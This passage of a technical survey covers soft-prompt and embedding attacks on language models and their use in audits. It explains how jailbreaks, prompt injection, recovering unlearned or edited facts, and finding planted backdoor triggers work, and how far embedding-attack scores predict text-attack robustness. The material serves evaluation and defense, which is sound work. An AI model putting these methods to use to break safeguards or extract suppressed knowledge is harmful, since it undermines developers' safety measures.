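With a threshold of 0.01, repeating one token has a distance of two to four vectors on both models, and repeating nine tokens has a distance of 17 to 64 vectors on the larger model. Next-token prediction didn't improve, as Nordby expected. An improvement on the original training data could have been a sign that the model was predicting less well than it could.

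The distance for repetition reflects both what it takes to trigger the skill of repeating, which these models have, and what it takes to specify the string. A nine-token string may need more vectors just because it is longer.

Chess was much harder to elicit. The smallest model's loss kept falling as the prompt grew to about 512 vectors. Even the model with the lowest loss struggled to produce legal moves, so the long prompts may have taught the models the notation rather than revealed any ability to play.

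The counts also depend on the optimizer. One vector didn't make Pythia-160M repeat the nine-token string reliably, although Kuratov and colleagues fitted 80 tokens into one vector on a model of the same size. Their task was easier in one respect, because their vector only had to start a single text, while Nordby's had to work after many different texts. But Nordby also trained his repetition prompts for only 512 steps on one consumer GPU. He reports that most of his experiments stopped before the loss had settled, and that in a pathfinding task 16 vectors sometimes did better than 64. The exact distances therefore shouldn't be treated as properties of the models, and experiments on such small models don't show how well the method works on large ones.

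### Why the nearest tokens mislead

An auditor might try to interpret a soft prompt by replacing each vector with its nearest token and reading the result. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues tested how misleading this can be in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021). They trained soft prompts for five text classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, adding a penalty on the squared distance between the prompt and the embeddings of an unrelated text.

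The experiments used 62 unrelated texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web. On average, the tokens nearest to the soft prompt matched the chosen text almost word for word, while accuracy fell by about 2% or less. In sentiment classification, it fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. A soft prompt that makes a model label film reviews correctly can therefore read as an instruction to do something else, or even the opposite. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and prompts for larger models were easier. The models tested are old and small, but the argument doesn't depend on their age.

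The tokens nearest a soft prompt may not show how it affects the model, partly because many different vectors have the same nearest token and the model can respond differently to each. Khashabi and colleagues defined the nearest token as the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector, so multiplying a vector by ten doesn't change its nearest token. In the jailbreak of Li, Fung and colleagues, the tokens nearest the altered embeddings were still those of the original request.

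There is also no single vector to interpret. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same vector, trained with different learning rates, and reached equally good solutions that were nearly at right angles to each other. An interpretation of one solution's direction would probably not apply to the others.

In 2023, Bailey and colleagues suggested that soft prompts work by exploiting the model, much as adversarial attacks do. Nordby accepts this description and says it suits his purpose, because he wants to know everything that inputs could make a model do. But an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned needs more evidence, because an exploit may work just as well on a model that has learned nothing relevant.

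### Controls for an audit

The most important control is to keep the answer out of the optimization. Limiting the number of vectors isn't enough, because one vector can hold far more information than a typical answer. The auditor can optimize the prompt to elicit a neutral opening to the response or, better, optimize a single prompt on some questions and test it on others. The test answers should not be predictable from the training answers. If most answers are "yes", for example, a prompt can score well by making the model say "yes" to everything.

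*Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes to extract information from GPT-2 and repeated the test on a copy with random weights. The prefixes scored well above chance on the random copy, apparently because they had learned which label was most common.

Theory also supports testing on new questions. Yu and colleagues prove that a hard prompt's success on its training questions reliably predicts its success on others only if the training questions far outnumber the prompt's tokens. But their guarantee is too loose to replace a direct test. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the two success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points would take about 90,000 training questions. Testing on a few hundred held-out questions would give a more precise estimate, and would also work for soft prompts.

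The auditor also needs to run the same attack on a control model that never learned the facts. If the attack recovers 30% of the answers from an unlearned model and 28% from the control, most of those answers were probably guesses. If it recovers only 4% from the control, much of the knowledge probably survived the unlearning. *Soft Prompt Threats* also attacked models that had unlearned part of TOFU, and the word overlap between the models' answers and the true ones rose from below 0.3 to at least 0.49. Running the same attack on the original Llama 2 as a control would show how much of that rise came from style and guessing.

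A suitable control model may not exist for facts that appear all over the internet. Invented facts solve this problem, but a model may store facts learned through brief fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared repeatedly in its original training data.

Sometimes the target has to contain the answer, as when an auditor tests whether a model memorized a particular passage. Random targets then show how much the vectors can supply without the model's memory. These targets should be short enough to carry about as many bits as the passage does for the control model, because a random string of the passage's length would be much harder to produce. If the random targets need no more vectors or steps than the passage, the attack's success on the passage is not evidence of memorization.

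The auditor should limit the number of vectors and steps in advance and use the same limits for every model and target. Chen and colleagues needed about three vectors per TOFU answer with 3,000 steps, but only one or two with 10,000, so a vector count is hard to interpret without a step count. The auditor can set the limits by lowering them until the attack fails on random targets and the control model, then check whether it still succeeds on the model under audit.

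Even a well-controlled audit can miss knowledge. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, a soft prompt of one vector recovered more answers than a soft prompt of twenty, so an auditor who tried only long prompts would have underestimated how much knowledge the model retained. A search may also fail because the optimizer is weak, or because the ability can be elicited only by changing the weights.

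## Can auditors find real text that triggers a behavior?

A hard prompt that makes a model reveal a private fact or recite a book is better evidence than a soft prompt that does the same. Anyone with access to the model can send the prompt and check the result, and the developer can send it again after trying to fix the problem. People can also read the prompt to see whether it contains the answer. There is much less room to hide an answer in a few tokens than in a single vector. A search that finds no such prompt is weak evidence that none exists, because searches over tokens often miss prompts that work.

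### Searching for the prompt and the output together

The attacks described so far mostly aim at a text chosen in advance, but an auditor may not know the exact words to look for. The question might be whether any French prompt makes a model continue in English. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, propose a method called ARCA that searches for a prompt x and an output o at the same time. The auditor writes a score φ(x, o) for the property of interest, and ARCA maximizes

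φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The second term favours outputs that the model is likely to produce. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, every token of o has a probability above 0.5, so greedy decoding will produce o.

ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. HotFlip's estimate works badly for output tokens. The gradient at an output token reflects the token's effect on later tokens, but not the probability of the token itself. For the last output token, the gradient of log p(o | x) is therefore zero. ARCA computes the missing probabilities exactly with one forward pass and uses gradients only for the rest. It averages those gradients over several random tokens, then computes the true score of the highest-ranked candidates and keeps the best.

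In a search for harmless prompts with toxic completions, ARCA reliably found examples in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues had to score toxicity token by token, because the search found outputs that neural classifiers mislabeled as toxic. An auditor can catch this error by reading the outputs.

ARCA can also search for prompts that lead to a fixed output. When the targets were the names of the 100 US senators, it succeeded in 72% of runs on GPT-2, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt and at most 5% for the relaxation method GBDA. Some of the prompts revealed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

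These searches often miss prompts that exist. Jones and colleagues tested them on three-token toxic comments, counting only the comments for which at least one run of any method had found a prompt. On GPT-2, an average run of ARCA succeeded on 58% of these comments, AutoPrompt on 29% and GBDA on 4%. An auditor who ran ARCA once would therefore have missed, on average, 42% of the outputs that the model was known to be able to produce. They list proving that a model lacks a failure as an unsolved problem.

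### Short prompts for long texts

An auditor who suspects that a model has memorized a text can search for a prompt that reproduces it, but the prompt must not simply contain the text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, limit the prompt's length for this reason. For a text y, let x\* be the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly y under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is

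ACR = |y| / |x\*|

where both lengths are in tokens. They count a text from the training data as memorized if the ratio exceeds 1.

The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" is 17 tokens long for Llama 2 13B. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found a 14-token prompt that produces it, a ratio of 17/14, or 1.21. The prompt "Repeat this:" followed by the quotation would have about 20 tokens and a ratio of 0.85, so it wouldn't count, because it is longer than the quotation. Without this length limit, success would be little evidence of memorization, since models can also repeat text they weren't trained on. When the researchers asked OLMo 2 32B, an open model, to repeat 50-token passages, it did so exactly for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of newer ones.

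Schwarzschild and colleagues search for the prompt with GCG, starting with five tokens. They try one token fewer after a success, and add five tokens and allow more steps after a failure. The shortest prompt they find may not be the shortest that exists, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one. A measured ratio below 1 therefore doesn't rule out that the model has memorized the text.

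The method passed its main checks. On Pythia models, it never found a prompt shorter than the target for 100 random token sequences, or for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. With Pythia-1.4B, it found a shorter prompt for almost half of the famous quotations.

They also used the ratio to test unlearning. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on TOFU's invented authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could not give any of the answers about those authors word for word when asked, but short prompts still made it reproduce a considerable share of them. A system prompt that forbade famous quotations was even less effective. It stopped Llama 2 7B Chat from giving a quotation when asked, but the search still found a way to elicit it with nearly as few added tokens as before.

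Cooper and colleagues object that a ratio above 1 doesn't prove memorization. They found a 22-token prompt that makes Llama 2 produce a 23-token sentence, a ratio of 1.05, although the basketball player Jalen Brunson said the sentence in 2026, long after Llama 2 was trained. The prompt reused several of the sentence's main words, which the definition allows. The counting argument from the previous section shows that most 23-token strings have no shorter prompt, but an ordinary English sentence is much more predictable than most strings.

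However, the test used here was looser than the original definition. In 11 of 16 runs, the published code had accepted a prompt that did not make the model reproduce the text. Cooper and colleagues instead required the target's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9, which a 23-token sentence can meet with a total probability of only 9% (0.9²³). The Brunson example therefore doesn't refute the original definition, but it shows that a ratio barely above 1 is poor evidence.

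Auditors can set a better threshold by using comparable texts that the model can't have seen. If a text's ratio is higher than those of 99 such texts, the risk of a false alarm is 1 in 100. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any score, if the auditor selects and tests the comparison texts in the same way as the suspect text.

### Prompts that activate an inner feature

Auditors may also want to know what activates a feature, which here means a single neuron or a direction in the hidden states. Researchers usually interpret a feature by finding the passages in a large text collection that activate it most. Searching over possible prompts instead can find inputs that the collection doesn't contain.

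The first attempts used relaxations. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) found that Gumbel-softmax search produced short phrases that activated neurons more strongly than phrases found by a simple search of a text collection. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) tried to adapt such methods to BERT, a larger model. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes those attempts as unsuccessful, because the activation could drop when the optimized embeddings were rounded to the nearest tokens. The neurons themselves may have been part of the difficulty, since *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel and colleagues, 2023) found that individual BERT neurons did not represent clear-cut units such as words.

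Thompson and colleagues search over tokens instead. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), extends GCG to a population of eight prompts. EPO optimizes each prompt to maximize the feature's activation minus a penalty for improbable text, and the penalty's strength varies across prompts. The auditor therefore gets prompts ranging from readable text with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation.

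The trade-off between a prompt's fluency and its effect appears in a search for 12-token prompts that make "dog" the most likely next token in Pythia-12B without using the word itself. With a prompt of perplexity 72, "dog" scored 1.58 below the best alternative. It scored 0.97 above at a perplexity of 91, and 4.62 above at 18,840. A perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above the average for 12-token passages from the model's training data.

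EPO often got stuck at prompts that no single swap could improve, so every 30 steps it discards all but one prompt and rebuilds its population from that. Even with these restarts, 60 runs on the same neuron reached maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. Above 5, the neuron responded almost only to phrases such as "for example", including the misspelling "exmaple". Below 5, it also responded to many unrelated prompts. An auditor whose only run ended at 2.4 would have learned little about what the neuron mainly detects.

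ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, is designed to avoid such dead ends by starting from several beam searches and keeping their results in separate groups. It then alternates between swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. Across 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. The comparison with EPO is somewhat uneven because EPO uses part of its computation to keep prompts readable.

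GCG's results depended on both the starting prompt and chance. On 50 features chosen to be difficult, a fluent starting prompt led to a higher activation than a random one in 62% of comparisons. Runs from the same starting prompt typically reached activations that differed by 20% of the strongest known example's activation.

Cardoso and colleagues also question whether penalizing improbable text makes the resulting prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly each prompt showed what a feature responds to. Adding the penalty to GCG made no significant difference, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher. GCG prompts that activated the feature more strongly were generally also clearer (a correlation of 0.645). A better search thus seems to help more than penalizing improbable text. But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature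 and its strongest examples, so the ratings don't show how well an auditor could interpret an unknown feature from the prompt alone.

### Recovering a planted trigger

A backdoor gives the auditor a specific text to find. The five backdoored models that Sheshadri and colleagues used came from a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, in which teams searched for the secret phrase planted in each model. The organizers scored a phrase by how harmful it made the model's answers, whether or not it matched the planted one. The best entries came close to the planted phrases on this measure, but none surpassed them. Training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens, so some leading teams narrowed the search by comparing the models' embedding tables, which an auditor with a single suspicious model could not do.

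Many strings can produce the same behavior as the trigger. Training a model on one trigger phrase may also make it respond to parts or variants of that phrase, and an ordinary jailbreak suffix can produce harmful answers without using the backdoor. Testing a string on a version of the model without the backdoor helps tell these cases apart. If the string works there too, it is probably an ordinary jailbreak.

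A trigger can also be almost impossible to find by search. Suppose it has five tokens and the model responds only when all five are correct. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible phrases. Every wrong phrase gives the same result, so there is no feedback to guide the search. The competition's searches could make progress only because imperfect guesses also changed the models' answers.

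### The same string in different tokens

An auditor can also look for suppressed knowledge without adding any text. Developers sometimes edit a single fact in a model, to correct it or make the model forget it, by adjusting the weights that seem to store it. They usually check the result with the canonical tokenization of a question. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) split the same strings into tokens in other ways. Across five models and six editing and unlearning methods, 38.6% of the alternative tokenizations brought back the old answer.

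Editing facts in Llama 3 with a method called MEMIT also had some effect on the alternative tokenizations. For questions about real authors, 70.1% of these tokenizations gave the original answer before the edit. Afterwards, 43.8% still did, and another 26.5% gave neither the old answer nor the new one.

Their attack, Toketive, uses this inconsistency to detect changed facts. It runs the canonical tokenization and records the answer and a hidden state about a third of the way through the model. It then looks for alternative tokenizations whose hidden states are moderately similar to the recorded one. If they are too similar, the edit is likely to affect them too, and if they are too different, the model may fail to process the question correctly.

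Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Rome" when the text has its canonical tokenization. Across 20 alternative tokenizations, it answers "Rome" 8 times, "Paris" 9 times and something else 3 times. Because few alternatives agree with the canonical answer, Toketive labels the fact as changed. It then ignores "Rome" and takes the most common remaining answer, "Paris", as the original answer. (The actual method draws separate samples for the two steps.) The search never uses the old answer, so that answer can't influence the choice of tokens.

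The original answer was the most common remaining answer in 60.9% of cases and among the five most common in 74.5%. Detection can produce many false alarms. On one set of facts in Llama 3, Toketive flagged 87.2% of the changed facts but also 15.2% of the unchanged ones. If a developer had changed only 1 fact in 100, about 95% of the flagged facts would be unchanged. The tests included only facts that the original model knew. A model that is unsure of an answer might also give inconsistent answers and look edited.

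The auditor needs the model's weights, or at least a way to submit token IDs and read hidden states, but doesn't need the original model, its training data or any further training. A developer could therefore pass an audit conducted through a text-only interface even if anyone who downloaded the weights could still recover the old facts.

Baser and colleagues tried to repair the edits by editing again in rounds, each time including the tokenizations that still brought back the old answer. After four rounds, the share of tokenizations that did so had fallen from 32% to 4%, but the unintended changes to related facts had grown to 8.6 times their original size.

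## Do continuous attack scores predict robustness to text attackers?

Searches over text are slow and often miss prompts that work, while an embedding attack takes seconds and rarely fails. Evaluators would save a lot of computation if they could use the success rate of embedding attacks to predict how well a model will resist people who can send only text. They could use this rate as an upper bound on what text attacks can achieve, as an estimate of the text attacks' success rate, or as a way to rank models.

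A score can be good for one of these uses and bad for another. Suppose embedding attacks succeed on 90%, 95% and 100% of requests for three models, and text attacks succeed on 10%, 40% and 80%. The embedding scores are valid upper bounds on text ASR and rank the models correctly, but the first model's score overestimates its text ASR by 80 points. If the embedding attacks succeeded on every request for all three models, the bounds would still be valid, but they would exclude no possible text ASR and could not rank the models.

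Strong embedding attacks often produce similar scores for very different models. In AdvBench tests by Li and colleagues, success rates varied much less across models when the attack moved the request's embeddings than when it used GCG. A stronger attack gives a more trustworthy bound but may be less useful for judging which model is safer.

### Predicting text attacks on 33 models

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, compared cheap measurements with a large set of text attacks on 33 open models. For each of 300 harmful requests, they tried 727 prompts on each model:

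- 250 from GCG, including prompts from the middle of its search
- 200 from AmpleGCG, a model trained to write suffixes like GCG's
- 112 from jailbreak templates that people had written
- 100 from AutoDAN, which recombines and edits such templates
- 40 from BEAST
- 25 from PAIR

A request counted as broken if any of the 727 prompts led to a response that two classifiers both judged harmful. The experiment took more than 7 million attempts.

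Beyer and colleagues then tried to predict these text scores from three measurements: sending the harmful request unchanged, writing the start of the model's reply (called prefilling), and running an embedding attack. The text attacks averaged 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, compared with about 5 seconds for the embedding attack and 1 second for each of the others. Testing one model on all 300 requests therefore takes about 144 hours with the text attacks and 25 minutes with the embedding attack.

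The embedding scores had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the text scores, so a fitted line can turn one into a fair estimate of the other. For ranking models, however, simply asking the harmful question worked better. Across six model families, its rank correlation with the text scores was 0.94, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the other two measurements. (The higher figure is presumably the embedding attack's, since Beyer and colleagues found prefilling the weakest predictor overall.)

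They also report Kendall's τ, which compares the models two at a time. It was 0.83 for direct requests and 0.73 and 0.61 for the other measurements. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which gives about 92%, 87% and 81%.

Direct requests predicted the actual text ASR poorly. Most models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, and only extremely vulnerable ones answered more. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, several of which answered almost none, the linear correlation with text ASR was only 0.62. Still, the small differences in how often these variants answered direct requests ranked them at least as well as the other measurements did.

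Detecting small differences between models takes many requests. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests has a 61% chance of answering none out of 50, but only a 5% chance of answering none out of 300. The embedding attack ranked the models better than direct requests did with fewer than 50 requests, but worse with 50 or more. Beyer and colleagues expect that more robust models will require more requests. A model that answers 0.1% of harmful requests would have a 74% chance of answering none out of 300. Embedding attacks may therefore regain their advantage on such models, provided they don't succeed on every request.

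Developers could also use a measurement that takes little compute to decide when to stop safety training. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers for between 1 and 300 steps, and all three measurements tracked the text score throughout training. Direct requests again gave the best ranking. They found a similar relationship for continuous adversarial training, but with only four checkpoints. The embedding score is also a less independent test there, because that training is designed to lower it.

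The 33 models behind these correlations were not independent cases, because about a third were checkpoints of one Llama 3 model. Nearly all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The text attacks used their recommended settings, and none was tailored to a particular defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks usually broke defenses whose published attack success rates were near zero. A score that perfectly predicted the results of standard attacks would have overestimated the robustness of those defenses just as much as the published rates did.

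The text score also depends on how researchers count successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. The average ASR was 96.0% when they checked for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged the same attacks. They also sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, and the model judge found at least one success for 50% of requests. Beyer and colleagues took only one response per prompt, so repeated sampling might make direct requests more informative for robust models.

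### Predicting attacks that the evaluator has not tried

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested whether changes to a model's vectors or weights can predict the success of new text attacks. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology and saved checkpoints from each, so they had 65 models in total. They measured how much each attack raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The same attack had to work for all the questions, so it could not simply supply the answer to one of them.

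Across the 65 models, the gains from attacks on embeddings and on hidden states each correlated with the gains from the best of five text attacks. The correlations were weaker for a private text attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The clearest predictors of that attack's gains were the gains from removing some of a model's weights and from fine-tuning it on harmless text. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst text result, including attacks on vectors or weights among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

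The results for jailbreaks were less clear, and they came from only nine models, too few to settle the question. Eight of the nine had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between continuous attack scores and the success of the best standard text attack, but they did find one with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack.

Fine-tuning gave the most cautious estimates. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the Institute's attack on 60. The containment rule doesn't guarantee this result, because it compares inputs to a fixed model and fine-tuning changes the model. The estimates can be far too high. For example, a model trained with circuit breakers scored 26% before any attack, 28% after the best text attack and 66% after the best attack on its vectors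 or weights.

All these models came from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and many were checkpoints from the same training run. Like the study by Beyer and colleagues, this one doesn't show whether the correlations hold for much larger models.

### A bound that disappeared

Under the containment rule, an embedding attack's success rate is an upper bound on the success rate of text attacks only if the search finds an attack whenever one exists. The developers of circuit breakers reported that an embedding attack succeeded on 9.6% of requests for Llama 3 8B and 15.7% for Mistral 7B. If those figures had been upper bounds, text suffixes of the same length could not have succeeded on a larger share of requests.

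Schwinn and Geisler repeated the test in 2024 with three changes.

1. The original attack used plain gradient descent, which was very sensitive to the step size. They used only the sign of each gradient entry and kept the same step size.
2. The original attack started from a row of "x" tokens. Models often produced the target opening and then continued with more of them. The new attack started from ordinary sentences asking the model to follow instructions.
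3. They generated a response every five steps, 20 in all, and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also checking 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

They did not tune any settings. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. When they read a sample of responses by hand, they found that the judge model had mislabeled one of the 20 it marked harmful and three of the 20 it marked harmless, so it probably did not inflate the result.

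The last increase comes partly from having more attempts. An evaluator who wants a bound should count any success, but then compare the result with a text attacker who also gets 20 attempts.

Schwinn and Geisler warn researchers to be cautious about reporting high robustness to unconstrained continuous attacks. For circuit breakers, their result replaces an apparent upper bound of about 10% on the success rate of text attacks with one of 100%. A bound of 100% rules nothing out, but it also doesn't show that text attacks can break circuit breakers.

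### How to tell a failed search from a robust model

Suppose an attack minimizes the loss x², starting at x = 1, and succeeds if the loss falls below 0.1. Each step of gradient descent subtracts 2αx from x, where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, the attack succeeds after six steps. With α = 0.001, the loss is still 0.67 after 100 steps. With α = 1, x alternates between 1 and −1, so the loss never changes. An evaluator who tried only the last two step sizes would wrongly report that the model is robust.

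Researchers developed checks for this problem in work on image classifiers, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reviews them for language models. The first check is that an attack should do better with more computation, and the second is that it should succeed when there is no limit on how much it can change the input. The second check is hard to apply to text, because unlimited automated text attacks often fail even on undefended models. It works better with embeddings, where an unlimited attack nearly always succeeds if the optimizer works.

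Running the attack on an undefended model can also help test it, but success there doesn't guarantee that it will work well on a defended one. The original embedding attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 80.4% of requests for ordinary Llama 3 but failed badly on the defended version. A new defense may require a different step size or starting point, so the evaluator should vary these on the defended model itself.

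If a text suffix breaks a request and an embedding attack with the same number of positions doesn't, the embedding search must have missed a solution. In the original results for Mistral, PAIR succeeded more often than the embedding attack. This was a warning sign of a missed solution but not proof, because PAIR rewrites the whole request instead of adding a suffix.

The evaluator should also check the loss and the responses to see whether the search missed its target or, as with the repeated "x" tokens, reached a target that was not enough.

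Another option is to test the optimizer on a problem known to have a solution. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The trigger would have to give the optimizer partial feedback to guide its search.

These checks also matter for newer defenses. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) train models to represent harmful instructions much like harmless ones, and use an embedding attack as an upper bound on attackers' strength. They vary the share of each embedding that the attacker controls from 1/32 to all of it. The attack succeeded less often against their strongest version with full control than against competing defenses with 1/32 control.

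Only the test that gives the attacker full control can bound text attacks, because swapping a token changes nearly all the numbers in its embedding. The attack's success against competing defenses shows that its optimizer can work, but the attack in the original test of circuit breakers also succeeded against competing defenses. Easley and Farquhar also report blocking more than 99% of PEZ attacks, but this is weak evidence of robustness to text attacks because PEZ is much worse than GCG at finding prompts.

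### Does more reasoning help against soft prompts?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, are less successful when the models write more before answering. One of the attacks used soft prompts, which OpenAI could optimize because it had the models' weights.

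The model received a mathematics problem and an instruction to ignore everything between two markers. The attacker controlled the vectors between the markers and tried to make the model give a wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Zaremba and colleagues sampled the model's reasoning on a set of training problems, then optimized the vectors to make that reasoning, followed by the wrong answer, more likely. They tested the vectors on new problems, varying how much the model reasoned.

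During optimization, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the usual length of a token embedding. With no limit on length, a few vectors were enough to bring the attack's success rate close to 100%. Zaremba and colleagues therefore ran another version that shortened the vectors to the average length of a token embedding every few steps. More reasoning lowered this version's success rate on nearly all the tasks, but with enough vectors the attack still worked well at every level of reasoning they tested. The model had the most trouble when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

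Neither version gives a useful upper bound on how often users limited to text could succeed. The unlimited attack almost always succeeds, so its bound is close to 100%. The limited attack excludes every token whose embedding is longer than average. Setting the limit at the length of the longest token embedding would have included them all. Zaremba and colleagues are also less confident that the limited attack reached its full strength, because the limit made optimization harder. More reasoning may have made it harder still, since the vectors then had to force a longer text.

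The experiment suggests that reasoning doesn't help only because text is hard to search, since more reasoning still helped when gradients removed much of that difficulty. In later work on images, *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) conclude that extra computation at inference helps mainly when the model is already robust enough to follow instructions under attack. They used gradients to alter images while instructing models to ignore any text in the picture. On a model without adversarial training, the instruction didn't help, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. On the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss at 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1.

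Direct tests with text are better evidence about text attackers than continuous attack scores are. When Zaremba and colleagues planted instructions in web pages, more reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in most settings. More reasoning gave little protection when a language model rewrote harmful requests, partly because many of the rewritten requests no longer clearly broke the rules. Human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little change across the three levels in between.

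In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, but refusals of harmful requests hardly changed on the models they tested. Longer reasoning also gives a model more room to write something harmful before its final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for signs of the planted instructions, one 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose.
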